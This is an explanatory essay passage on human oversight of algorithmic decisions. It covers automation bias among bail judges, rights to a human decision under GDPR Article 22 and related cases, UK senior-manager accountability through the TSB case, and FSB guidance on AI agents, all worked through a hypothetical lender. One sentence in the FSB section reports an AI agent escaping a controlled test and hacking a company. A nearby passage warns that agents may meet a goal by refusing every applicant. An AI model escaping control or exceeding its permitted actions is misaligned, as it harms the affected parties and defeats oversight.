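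People may also agree with a recommendation because agreeing is safer for them. Albright, an economist, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation, such as when a defendant they released commits a crime.

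Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made them more cautious for a few weeks without making their decisions more accurate.

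The lender's officers would face similar pressure. An officer who overrides a refusal is blamed for the loss if the borrower defaults, but no loss is recorded when an officer accepts the refusal of someone who would have repaid. Officers who want to avoid blame will therefore agree with the model's refusals, though they may still end up in the moral crumple zone, blamed for other failures they had little control over.

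#### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewing a machine's answers gives less practice than working out one's own. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not randomise anyone, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain some of the drop.

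If the effect is real, officers may become a less reliable permanent backstop as the model improves, because they will have had less practice thinking for themselves when the model fails. New officers might never learn to assess an application. The lender could have officers decide some files without seeing the model's answer, which would keep them in practice and show whether their judgment still improves decisions. This would take more time, and if the model is better than the officers, the applicants in those files would get worse decisions.

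#### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, brought many of these worries together. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that most of them require something people cannot do, since the evidence suggests that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also thinks the policies give false comfort, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the official who checks its output, and blame that official when things go wrong.

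Before the agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green wants it to justify using one at all and show by testing that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification. At the lender, this would mean running the model with and without officer overrides on similar applications, and dropping or redesigning the overrides if they made decisions worse.

Defenders of human authority could argue that most of the failures happen because people have too little time and the wrong incentives. That argument fits Cigna's doctors, who couldn't be expected to review a claim in a second. It fits the bail judges less well, because they frequently disagreed with the algorithm and were mostly wrong to do so. But one in ten of those judges did the job well, so Green's general claim that people can't do it also needs qualifying.

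### When overrides have helped

The best-supported condition for a person to improve on a machine's decisions is that the person knows something relevant that the machine does not. Angelova and colleagues built a program to predict each judge's decisions from the information in the original algorithm. The judges who beat the algorithm also made much better decisions than the program predicted for them, so they must have been using other useful information. The weaker judges made worse decisions than the program predicted for them. They had access to the same extra information, such as notes about a defendant's mental health or threats to a witness, but it made their decisions less accurate.

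The difference seems to come from what each group of judges paid attention to. Weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on the warning signs listed in the report. They also jailed more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford the bail.

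Evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research finding that most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. They also cite a study showing that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

Letting only the good deciders override requires knowing who they are. The bail study could estimate how many judges were good but could not reliably identify them. The better judges and the rest had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges averaged about 610 cases each over three and a half years. A loan officer handles that many in a little over six days, so the lender could identify its good officers much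 sooner, though it would first have to wait to see which borrowers defaulted.

More time would presumably help people find and check private information, but there is less evidence for this than one might expect. The stronger judges worked in the same hurried court as the weaker ones. At the lender, 15 minutes gives an officer time to call an employer but doesn't ensure that the officer asks the right question.

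Officers are more independent if they write down a decision before seeing the model's answer, so they can't simply copy it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) mentions designs with a similar purpose, which prompt people to think before they accept a recommendation. Officers also need to be able to disagree without risking their jobs. Albright's results suggest that they will otherwise lean towards whatever answer protects them from blame. A lender could judge each officer on a year's overrides together rather than on single defaults.

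People also need to find out how their decisions turned out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare laboratory studies in which ordinary people predicted reoffending. In one study, participants learned after each case whether they had been right, and they did about as well as a commercial risk tool. Participants in studies without that feedback did considerably worse. Bail judges and hiring managers rarely get such clear feedback, though Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers who work alongside the people they hire may have a better chance to correct mistaken beliefs.

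Loan officers see the loans that fail but never see which refused applicants would have repaid. The lender could fix this by approving one randomly chosen application each day from the 150 that the model proposes to refuse. The lender earns £800 on a repaid loan and loses £9,200 on a default, so if 15% of these borrowers defaulted, each such loan would cost £700 on average, or £14,000 a month for twenty of them. After a year the lender would have 240 outcomes that it could not otherwise have observed, and could start to tell whether the officers or the model had been right about them. A court could hardly do the same, because releasing defendants at random would put other people at risk.

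## Do people have a right to have a human decide about them?

A right can be worth having even if using it doesn't improve the result. American defendants, for example, may represent themselves at trial even when a lawyer would serve them better. So the evidence that people often make a machine's good decisions worse doesn't settle whether a loan applicant is entitled to a human decision. Many countries already recognise a similar right in law, but it usually gives people less than its name suggests.

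### From France in 1978 to the GDPR

France's data law of 1978 barred courts from judging anyone's conduct on the basis of an automated profile of their personality. Officials and businesses could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. In 1995 a European directive required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation. In response, Italy banned such decisions outright in court proceedings and gave people a weaker right to object when a private body made the decision.

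These laws seem to have had little effect. Huq mentions a single decision on the 1995 rule, in which a German court held that the rule didn't cover credit scoring. He also found little evidence of why the drafters wanted the rule. One scholar suggests they feared that automation would shrink people's role in important decisions, but Huq replies that this only restates the rule. Without a recorded reason, we can't tell whether the drafters saw human decisions as a safeguard against the crude computers of the time or as something people would always be owed.

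Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), finds versions of a right to a human decision in China's 2021 data protection law, an African Union convention and the consumer laws of some American states, and argues that it is well on its way to becoming a human right. But the versions differ a good deal. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions altogether. A 2018 Council of Europe convention may require less than any of these, because its wording seems to allow a fully automated decision that takes the person's views into consideration.

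### Article 22, step by step

The best-known version of this right is Article 22 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). It applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

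"Solely" is the hardest word in Article 22 to interpret. The regulation's preamble refers to decisions "without any human intervention", though LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, notes that the preamble only indicates how to read the law. Taken literally, "solely" would let a lender avoid Article 22 by having an officer press a button. European regulators have therefore said that human review counts only if it is meaningful, but Huq points out that the regulation doesn't explain how to assess that. Courts can look at what the reviewers actually do. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber cut off drivers it suspected of fraud.

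Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the lender's refusals if its officers spent sixteen minutes on each case, called the applicant's employer and sometimes changed the proposed answer. It probably would apply if they accepted every proposed refusal within seconds, but the applicant would get the same letter either way.

Even a fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

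Article 22 generally bans machine decisions, but for many businesses it works as a right of appeal. A lender that can rely on the contract exception, for example, may let its model refuse 150 people a day, provided that a person reviews the case of anyone who asks.

How many businesses can use the contract exception depends on whether automation can count as "necessary" when officers could handle the applications. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed signs that national governments would keep the article's existing structure. The Council of the EU's April 2026 note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, confirms that the compromise text kept the ban and its limited exceptions. But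 the text would add that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Having five officers available would then no longer rule out the exception for the lender.

EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. For now, Article 22 applies as adopted in 2016.

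### When a score is already a decision

A lender turned down a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The lender couldn't have explained the score either, because credit agencies don't generally tell lenders how they calculate scores.

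In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, people in OQ's position could be left without an explanation, because the scoring agency would not have made a decision and the bank couldn't explain the score. It also held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

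The court considered who had real authority over the decision, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, and not just who had formal authority. Suppose the lender buys its scores from an agency and its officers overturn only two of 150 proposed refusals a day. Producing the score is then probably the decision for the purposes of Article 22, whoever signs the letter. The court relied partly on the fact that a separate agency produced the score, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to a model that the lender builds and runs itself.

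The court did not outlaw credit scores or order banks to have people decide. It left the German court to work out whether German law authorised the scoring, and noted that court's serious doubts that the German provision was compatible with Article 22.

### The judge who may look at the score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge who sent him to prison had seen a high-risk rating from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its formula secret. Loomis argued that the judge's use of the rating denied him due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

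In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the program used public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check and dispute the information behind the rating. But the court held that a risk score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. Wisconsin judges may therefore consult the score but need other reasons for the sentence.

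To test human authority, the European court relied on evidence of how often banks followed the score, while the Wisconsin court accepted the trial judge's explanation that other factors supported the sentence. The Wisconsin test is easier to satisfy, because judges can sincerely list other reasons without knowing how much the score influenced them.

American constitutional law protects the right to a human decider more firmly at trial. Huq argues that if the right to a jury prevents a judge from replacing jurors, it must also prevent a machine from doing so. The jury right protects defendants who go to trial, but it wouldn't help most people who face a bail score or a benefits check.

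### Oversight and appeal

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or assist judges. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop* (2026) examines this duty in the case of judges.

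Generally, none of this requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 doesn't yet bind most of the systems it was written for. The new starting dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The AI part of the package became law this summer. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that it was adopted on 29 June 2026.

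The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 from the EU and relaxed it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on most lawful grounds, but decisions that use sensitive data remain subject to tighter limits. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Any assessment of that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The data protection regulator issued draft guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

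US federal law gives people no general right to have a human decide about them. California's privacy regulations, which businesses must follow from January 2027, give consumers a right to opt out of some significant automated decisions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

### Machines that may approve but not refuse

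California is stricter about health insurance. Since January 2025 a state law has barred insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must make that judgment. The ban doesn't mention approvals, so software may be allowed to approve a request by itself, although the law also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians. Cigna's reviewers were doctors too, so requiring a clinician doesn't ensure that anyone reads the file.

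AllotNet's rule for humanitarian aid is similarly asymmetric. The case for it is that a wrong refusal usually hurts the person more than a wrong approval, so scarce human time should go to refusals.

The distinction doesn't hold when the budget is fixed, because approving one person means refusing another. AllotNet ranks households and plans within a budget before people review the queue. Suppose the budget covers 3,000 households and a family ranks 5,000th. The software has not rejected them, but they will get nothing unless a reviewer moves them up and somebody else down. A person who reviews only the families at the bottom can't make that comparison. Approvals can also do harm in lending, where a borrower may take on a debt they can't afford.

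### Laws without an end date

None of these laws expires when machines reach a set level of accuracy. Article 22 would apply to the lender's model even if the model made half as many mistakes as the officers. The British law would still let people ask for human intervention, and California would still require a clinician. Legislators can relax the rules, as the United Kingdom did, but Parliament didn't need proof that machines had improved before it acted.

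Even so, the justification for these requirements is mostly temporary, because most of the published reasons for them would no longer apply if machines were better. The GDPR's preamble cites errors and discrimination. Under the AI Act, human oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the amount of oversight depends on the risk. The laws themselves will stay in force until somebody changes them.

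In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price complain that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. They list several possible roles, including correcting errors, keeping a system running when it fails, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, taking responsibility, slowing things down, and serving as "warm bodies" to preserve human jobs. Lawmakers who leave the role unstated tend to assume that adding a person combines human and machine strengths, but it may instead combine their weaknesses.

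The design of the role depends on what the human is there to do. A loan officer who has to catch the model's errors needs time, outside information and practice. One who explains refusals to applicants who are upset needs patience and a good understanding of the model, but may not need the power to reverse its decisions. If the purpose is to slow the lender down, a compulsory 24-hour delay might work as well as a human reviewer. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* raises similar questions about American bills, such as whether workers are trained to interpret the system and free to reject its recommendations.

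### Huq's four possible grounds

Huq considers four kinds of reason that could support a general right to a human decision. He limits himself to government decisions about benefits and coercion, where he thinks the case is arguably strongest.

**Accuracy** is the simplest ground for such a right. Huq notes that the US Supreme Court has avoided recognising a personal right to a correct decision. Due process requires only a procedure with an acceptable overall error rate, and machines often make fewer errors than humans on tasks that both can do. Machine errors that fall more heavily on one racial group are a serious equality problem, but human errors can be just as uneven and more frequent.

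Another ground for this right is **the interests of the person affected**, who may want to take part in the decision and give reasons. Huq doubts that taking part requires a human decider. Standing before an official who quickly ranks you can be humiliating, and some people may prefer an impersonal process. He also doesn't think the hope of mercy can support a right, since nobody is entitled to mercy.

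The interest in giving reasons is harder to dismiss. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost a chance at federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. Cases like this make it natural to want a person who can hear an objection.

Huq answers that a right for Taylor must also be a right for everyone else. People who were correctly refused will appeal too, and those with money, education or a willingness to lie may do so more often. Reversing a correct refusal can do serious harm, for example if someone released on bail commits a violent crime. He also points to American federal sentencing, where the differences between judges' sentences nearly doubled in some places after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from the sentencing guidelines. Some studies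 also found that racial disparities grew.

The same thing could happen at the lender. Suppose ten of its 150 daily refusals are mistakes. Those ten applicants have a true default risk of 4%, while the other 140 have a risk of 15%. Four of the ten appeal, and so do 28 of the 140. If the officers reverse three of the four mistaken refusals and seven of the 28 correct ones, the lender on average gains £400 on each of the three loans and loses £700 on each of the seven. The appeals then cost it £3,700 a day, not counting the officers' pay.

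Huq has two further objections to human review of refusals. First, where the law bases a decision on a fixed list of facts, an applicant's other reasons are irrelevant even if a human hears them. Second, if the model lacks a relevant fact, adding it helps everyone, while reversing one refusal helps one person and may delay fixing the model.

Another argument for a right to a human decision concerns **the quality of the decision procedure**. People may feel that the state owes them reasons and should treat them as individuals. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons, and that designers build reasons into a model when they choose its goal and data. Human officials also generalise from one person to another, and a machine can take account of personal details.

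Huq allows one qualification, which he illustrates with a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who sees a blue screen has better grounds for saying what colour it was than someone who knows only the general rate, because the first person's belief depends on the screen's actual colour. Similarly, a court that punishes someone for a past act should want evidence about that act. A rule that punishes people for belonging to a risky group gives them little reason to behave well. But this is an argument about evidence, and most of the government systems Huq examined made predictions rather than establishing guilt.

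Finally, Huq considers wider harms. Automation may make a power so easy to use that governments use it too often, as with drones that could kill without an operator. It may also give large organisations more power over individuals, or stop legal rules from developing case by case. Huq takes these worries seriously and accepts that there might be a duty to keep people involved in drone strikes. But he doesn't think an individual right would usually solve the problem, because individuals complaining separately have little power against a government or a large company. Audits, or breaking up concentrated power, would address it more directly.

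### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The machine should not rely on flawed data, should meet the usual standards of the industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not use a machine where there is no suitable outcome to predict or where the decision needs ethical judgment. The limit on ethical judgment is temporary, because it rests on what machines could do in 2020 and in the future he could foresee.

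The proposal would have helped the people whom Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused of fraud, because a system whose findings are wrong 85% of the time is not well calibrated. It would do less for Taylor if the background check was generally reliable. Huq says one mistake doesn't by itself establish a legal or moral wrong, just as criminal courts accept that they will sometimes convict an innocent person.

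The comparison with courts also helps Huq's opponents, because courts accept some risk of error when they set the standard of proof but still let a convicted person appeal. The person affected by a decision often has information that shows a mistake in their case, while an audit of average performance may never find that mistake. Huq concedes that reviewing individual cases might help reveal wider faults.

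The lender could also make its appeals more selective by having officers reverse a refusal only when the applicant proved a factual error, such as a stranger's debts on their file. Officers might then still correct the three mistakes without reversing any of the 28 correct refusals. Huq would be right that some dishonest applicants would forge documents, but reviewers wouldn't have to believe every applicant.

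Defenders of the right can also object to testing each ground separately. Shany lists concerns about arbitrariness, accountability, participation, discrimination and dignity, and several of them together may justify a right that none could justify alone. Sümeyye Elif Biber argues that automated decision-making is partly a social practice and so needs meaningful human participation. Huq set out to test a general right, so a narrower one could survive his argument. He is not convinced that a state is legitimate only if people can take part personally in decisions about them, but he admits that he has no full answer to that claim.

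But much of this supports a right to contest a decision, which might not require a human reviewer. A language model can now read an applicant's letter, ask for a document and notice that the debts belong to someone else, though in 2020 it was reasonable to suppose that only a person could consider a fact the decision model had no input for. If an independent machine did this better than the officers, Taylor's case would be a reason to guarantee her an appeal to that machine. People might still be owed a human reviewer on grounds of dignity, but that argument could not also rely on humans being more accurate.

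### Before, after and above the loop

In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Jeremias Adams-Prassl considers the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". Like Huq, he rejects a general right to have a person in the loop. He wants the law to protect human agency, meaning people's ability to shape and challenge automated decisions, by involving people before, after and above the loop.

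Before the loop, borrowers' representatives could help decide whether the lender should use a model and which facts it may take as inputs. After the loop, a refused applicant could have the right to see the evidence, correct it and appeal. Above the loop, the board or a regulator could change the cut-off or shut the model down. These people have different powers, and none of them has to approve 500 applications a day.

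Giving borrowers' representatives influence over a lender's rules would protect applicants from some problems that a human decider would not. An officer who sympathises with a self-employed plumber can reverse one refusal, but representatives who see the figures for all self-employed applicants can demand a change in how the lender measures income. This influence is harder to exercise than a right to a human decision, which the plumber needs only to request, because it usually requires somebody with the time and knowledge to argue on his behalf.

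## Who has to answer for a financial firm's automated decisions?

Borrowers' representatives can ask a lender to change how it measures income, but they will fail unless someone at the lender has the power to make the change and something to lose by refusing. British financial regulators have spent a decade trying to ensure that such a person exists. Their rules make named managers accountable for parts of a firm, whether people or software do the work there.

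### A name for each part of the business

After the 2008 financial crisis, few senior bankers faced any personal penalty. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that they could plead ignorance or blame collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 7 March 2016 and now covers most British financial firms, is meant to remove both excuses.

Two regulators run the UK's Senior Managers Regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, such as chief executive or head of risk. It must also submit a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of. If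 a lender's model starts wrongly refusing applicants, the regulator can check these statements to see whose area includes the model.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators can act against a manager who failed to take the steps they could reasonably be expected to take to prevent a breach in their area, or who broke the regulators' conduct rules. Those rules require reasonable steps to keep the business under effective control and within the law. The manager does not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

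A law Parliament passed in 2013 would have required a manager whose area had broken the rules to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. That provision never took effect. Instead, the regulator has to prove that the firm broke a rule, that this person was the senior manager responsible for the activity at the time, and that they did less than someone in their position could reasonably be expected to do.

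The credit director is not at fault merely because the lender's model unlawfully discriminates. The regulator must say what a competent director would have done about the model and show that this one didn't do it. This may be more difficult when the system is hard to understand.

A single model can also fall within several managers' areas. At a large lender, the head of lending may have chosen it, while the chief information officer runs it and the head of risk is supposed to test it. Addleshaw Goddard asks whether one senior manager should be responsible for AI systems. That person would be easy to identify, but the head of lending might then treat a bad model as somebody else's problem.

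### The TSB case

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its data and services to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data arrived intact, but the services did not work properly, and customers had trouble banking online, by phone and in all 550 branches. TSB took until December to resolve the disruption, which affected 1.9 million people. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer at the time.

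Abarca was an approved senior manager, and his statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's dealings with SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent company, which built the platform with the help of outside suppliers.

On 5 April, seventeen days before the new platform went live, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished. The letter referred to confirmations from the outside suppliers, some of which had not yet arrived. The PRA found that these assurances were partly statements of good intention about unfinished work, and that the suppliers had attached caveats. In his sign-off, Abarca wrote one paragraph saying that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied the letter could be relied on. The board's papers did not include the letter.

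He had not checked whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' promises, and he had not made sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after several smaller launches on the new platform ran into trouble. The PRA concluded that he had failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its supplier properly.

The regulator set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. He had already helped to postpone the migration once, and the PRA accepted that he believed it would go ahead only when the bank was ready. The bank paid a joint penalty of £48.65 million to the two regulators, according to the Bank of England.

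A lender that buys a scoring model could easily repeat Abarca's mistake, even though the case concerned a computer migration rather than an automated decision about anyone. The model's maker might write to the credit director that the model is accurate and fair, and that the last tests will finish next week. A director who forwarded this to the board as good news would be doing roughly what Abarca did. A more careful director would wait for the results, ask how the model performs for self-employed applicants, and reassess the maker if a pilot went badly, none of which requires deciding individual applications.

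Because Abarca settled, no tribunal ruled on whether the PRA had interpreted "reasonable steps" correctly. The case shows how a regulator applies the phrase, but a manager who challenged a similar fine might win.

### Five levels from operator to observer

A manager can question a supplier, but it is less clear how anyone supervises software that plans its own work and changes after installation. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official there, to examine how AI could affect retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human still does. The table applies these levels to the lender and gives his view of how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each one.

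| Level | Human's role | What it could look like at the lender | How the regime copes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An officer has software summarise a bank statement | It works well |
| 2 | Collaborator | An officer and the software work out an applicant's income together | It works well |
| 3 | Consultant | The software recommends a refusal and an officer decides | It works well, but the officer may need to challenge the software effectively |
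| 4 | Approver | The software prepares the refusal and an officer authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5 | Observer | The model refuses applicants within the board's limits and officers monitor the results | Control is hard to demonstrate and accountability is harder to exercise |

Levels 3 and 4 both keep a human in the loop. At level 5, the officers are on the loop if they can still step in. If people only set limits and watch totals, they are in command but neither in nor on the loop.

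Mills says the British framework has "sound foundations under increasing strain". None of the firms he heard from wanted to change how the regime assigns accountability, but they wanted the regulators to explain what would count as reasonable steps as systems became more autonomous. The law firm Slaughter and May comments in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* that he pushes the existing approach "to its limit".

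Mills may put the start of the strain on the regime too late, because the levels describe formal authority, which may differ from real authority. An officer who has 4.8 minutes for each application and accepts every recommended refusal is at level 3 on paper, where the regime supposedly works well. In practice the model is deciding, as at level 5, but without the monitoring an observer should provide. Mills warns that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, poorly informed or too ready to agree. A credit director who reported only the official level to the FCA would give it a misleading picture.

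In his table, accountability remains clear at the highest level, but he warns in the text of a possible gap between what AI systems do and the regulator's ability to identify who was in fact responsible. Both can be true if the table is about who must answer to the regulator and the text is about who was at fault. The statement of responsibilities will always tell the regulator whom to question, but the regulator may still be unable to show that this person did anything wrong, and perhaps no one deserves blame.

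One of his arguments for keeping personal accountability is that a firm racing its rivals to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business. A manager who could lose part of their own income has less reason to do so, although Abarca's penalty was small compared with the bank's.

#### The regulator's own machines

Mills would let firms move towards level 5 under supervision, but he recommends that the FCA itself stop at level 4, developing its AI to the consultant and approver levels, "not Observer". Software could sort firms' reports, look for patterns across the market and draft a demand for information. A human supervisor would approve the demand, and humans would make the decisions on intervention and enforcement.

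His reason is that supervisors should remain responsible for the key decisions and exercise judgement in them. He sets no standard of accuracy at which they could hand these decisions to a machine, so his position reads more like a permanent requirement than most of what regulators ask of firms. But he is advising on how the FCA should develop, and he does not argue that people would have to keep these decisions even if machines were better at making them.

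The FCA will soon have to apply the distinction. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the regulator is building an AI agent to help supervise the transaction reports of about 9,000 small firms. If the agent raises 300 queries a day and one supervisor approves them all in one morning, the FCA will have the same problem as the lender.

### What the FCA found in firms

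On 19 October 2026, the FCA followed the review with a set of examples, *AI in financial services* (2026), which includes 20 short case studies. It had promised the examples in March after a recommendation from a parliamentary committee, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). By the time it published them, 86% of firms were using AI, according to a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England cited by The Paypers.

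The FCA proposed no new rules. It expects senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks of AI in their own areas, and to get expert help where they need it. It also wants human oversight to be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

Some firms put AI tools to work before deciding who would govern them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to raise them or to challenge a decision, and adding controls afterwards left gaps in accountability. At a lender, for example, an officer might notice the model misreading maternity pay and tell the data team, which regards lending policy as the credit director's job and doesn't pass the problem on. The director would still be named in the statement of responsibilities but wouldn't know there was a problem to fix.

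Others did better, including one firm that had set up an independent ethics panel to examine proposed uses before deployment. The Paypers also reports that the FCA wants firms to tell it about serious AI failures and near misses, which would help the regulator find out what a sensible manager ought to have known.

The FCA accepts that firms may be unable to explain a complex system in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the regulator still holds them accountable for the outcomes, and it criticises firms for explaining how a model works without showing that customers are treated well. These priorities are sensible, because a technical explanation is of little use to an applicant if the lender has never checked how many similar people it wrongly refuses.

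### When should a machine have to ask?

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 10 June, contains twelve practices for financial institutions, including one on human oversight. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), under the draft, firms should match oversight to how important and risky a use of AI is, and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

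The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the board's draft advice on oversight as shaped by the limits of human review at scale. Software may have to do much of the monitoring, but the institution and its managers remain accountable.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point in a speech that month, doubting that a human could be in the loop for every action an agent takes. If the lender's agent takes 30 steps for each application, such as fetching a credit record or asking for a payslip, 500 applications a day would involve 15,000 steps. Five officers working eight hours without a break would have less than ten seconds to approve each step.

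The FSB published its final text on 15 October. Before then, CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, one of several incidents that worried policymakers. The final text says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval.

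At the lender, the agent might have to stop and ask an officer if a loan is above £20,000, if the estimated risk is within half a percentage point of the 8% limit, or if the applicant mentions a recent death in the family. If these triggers caught 40 of the day's 500 applications, the officers would have an hour for each. The agent would decide the other 460 itself.

Triggers for human review miss problems that nobody anticipated. An applicant whose records have been mixed up with a stranger's may get a wrong score of 25% with high confidence, too far from the limit to trigger a review. A firm that is short of staff can also loosen the triggers until the queue is manageable, so somebody has to answer for where they are set.

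The FSB also withdrew its draft advice that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager who tells a new loan officer to reduce defaults can assume they won't do it by refusing every applicant, but whoever has to answer for an agent may need to spell out that limit. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) also quotes the final text's warning that agents' "actions and capabilities" can change over time, especially if they get new tools or instructions. A test from January may therefore be poor evidence about the same agent in June, much as SABIS's letter was poor evidence about tests that were still running.

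The FSB's material offers little evidence on whether human oversight works. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) identifies a theme in the draft's case studies: successful deployments kept meaningful human oversight of important or customer-facing decisions. We can't tell from case studies whether these firms would have done as well, or better, with less oversight.

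### Europe, India and the United States

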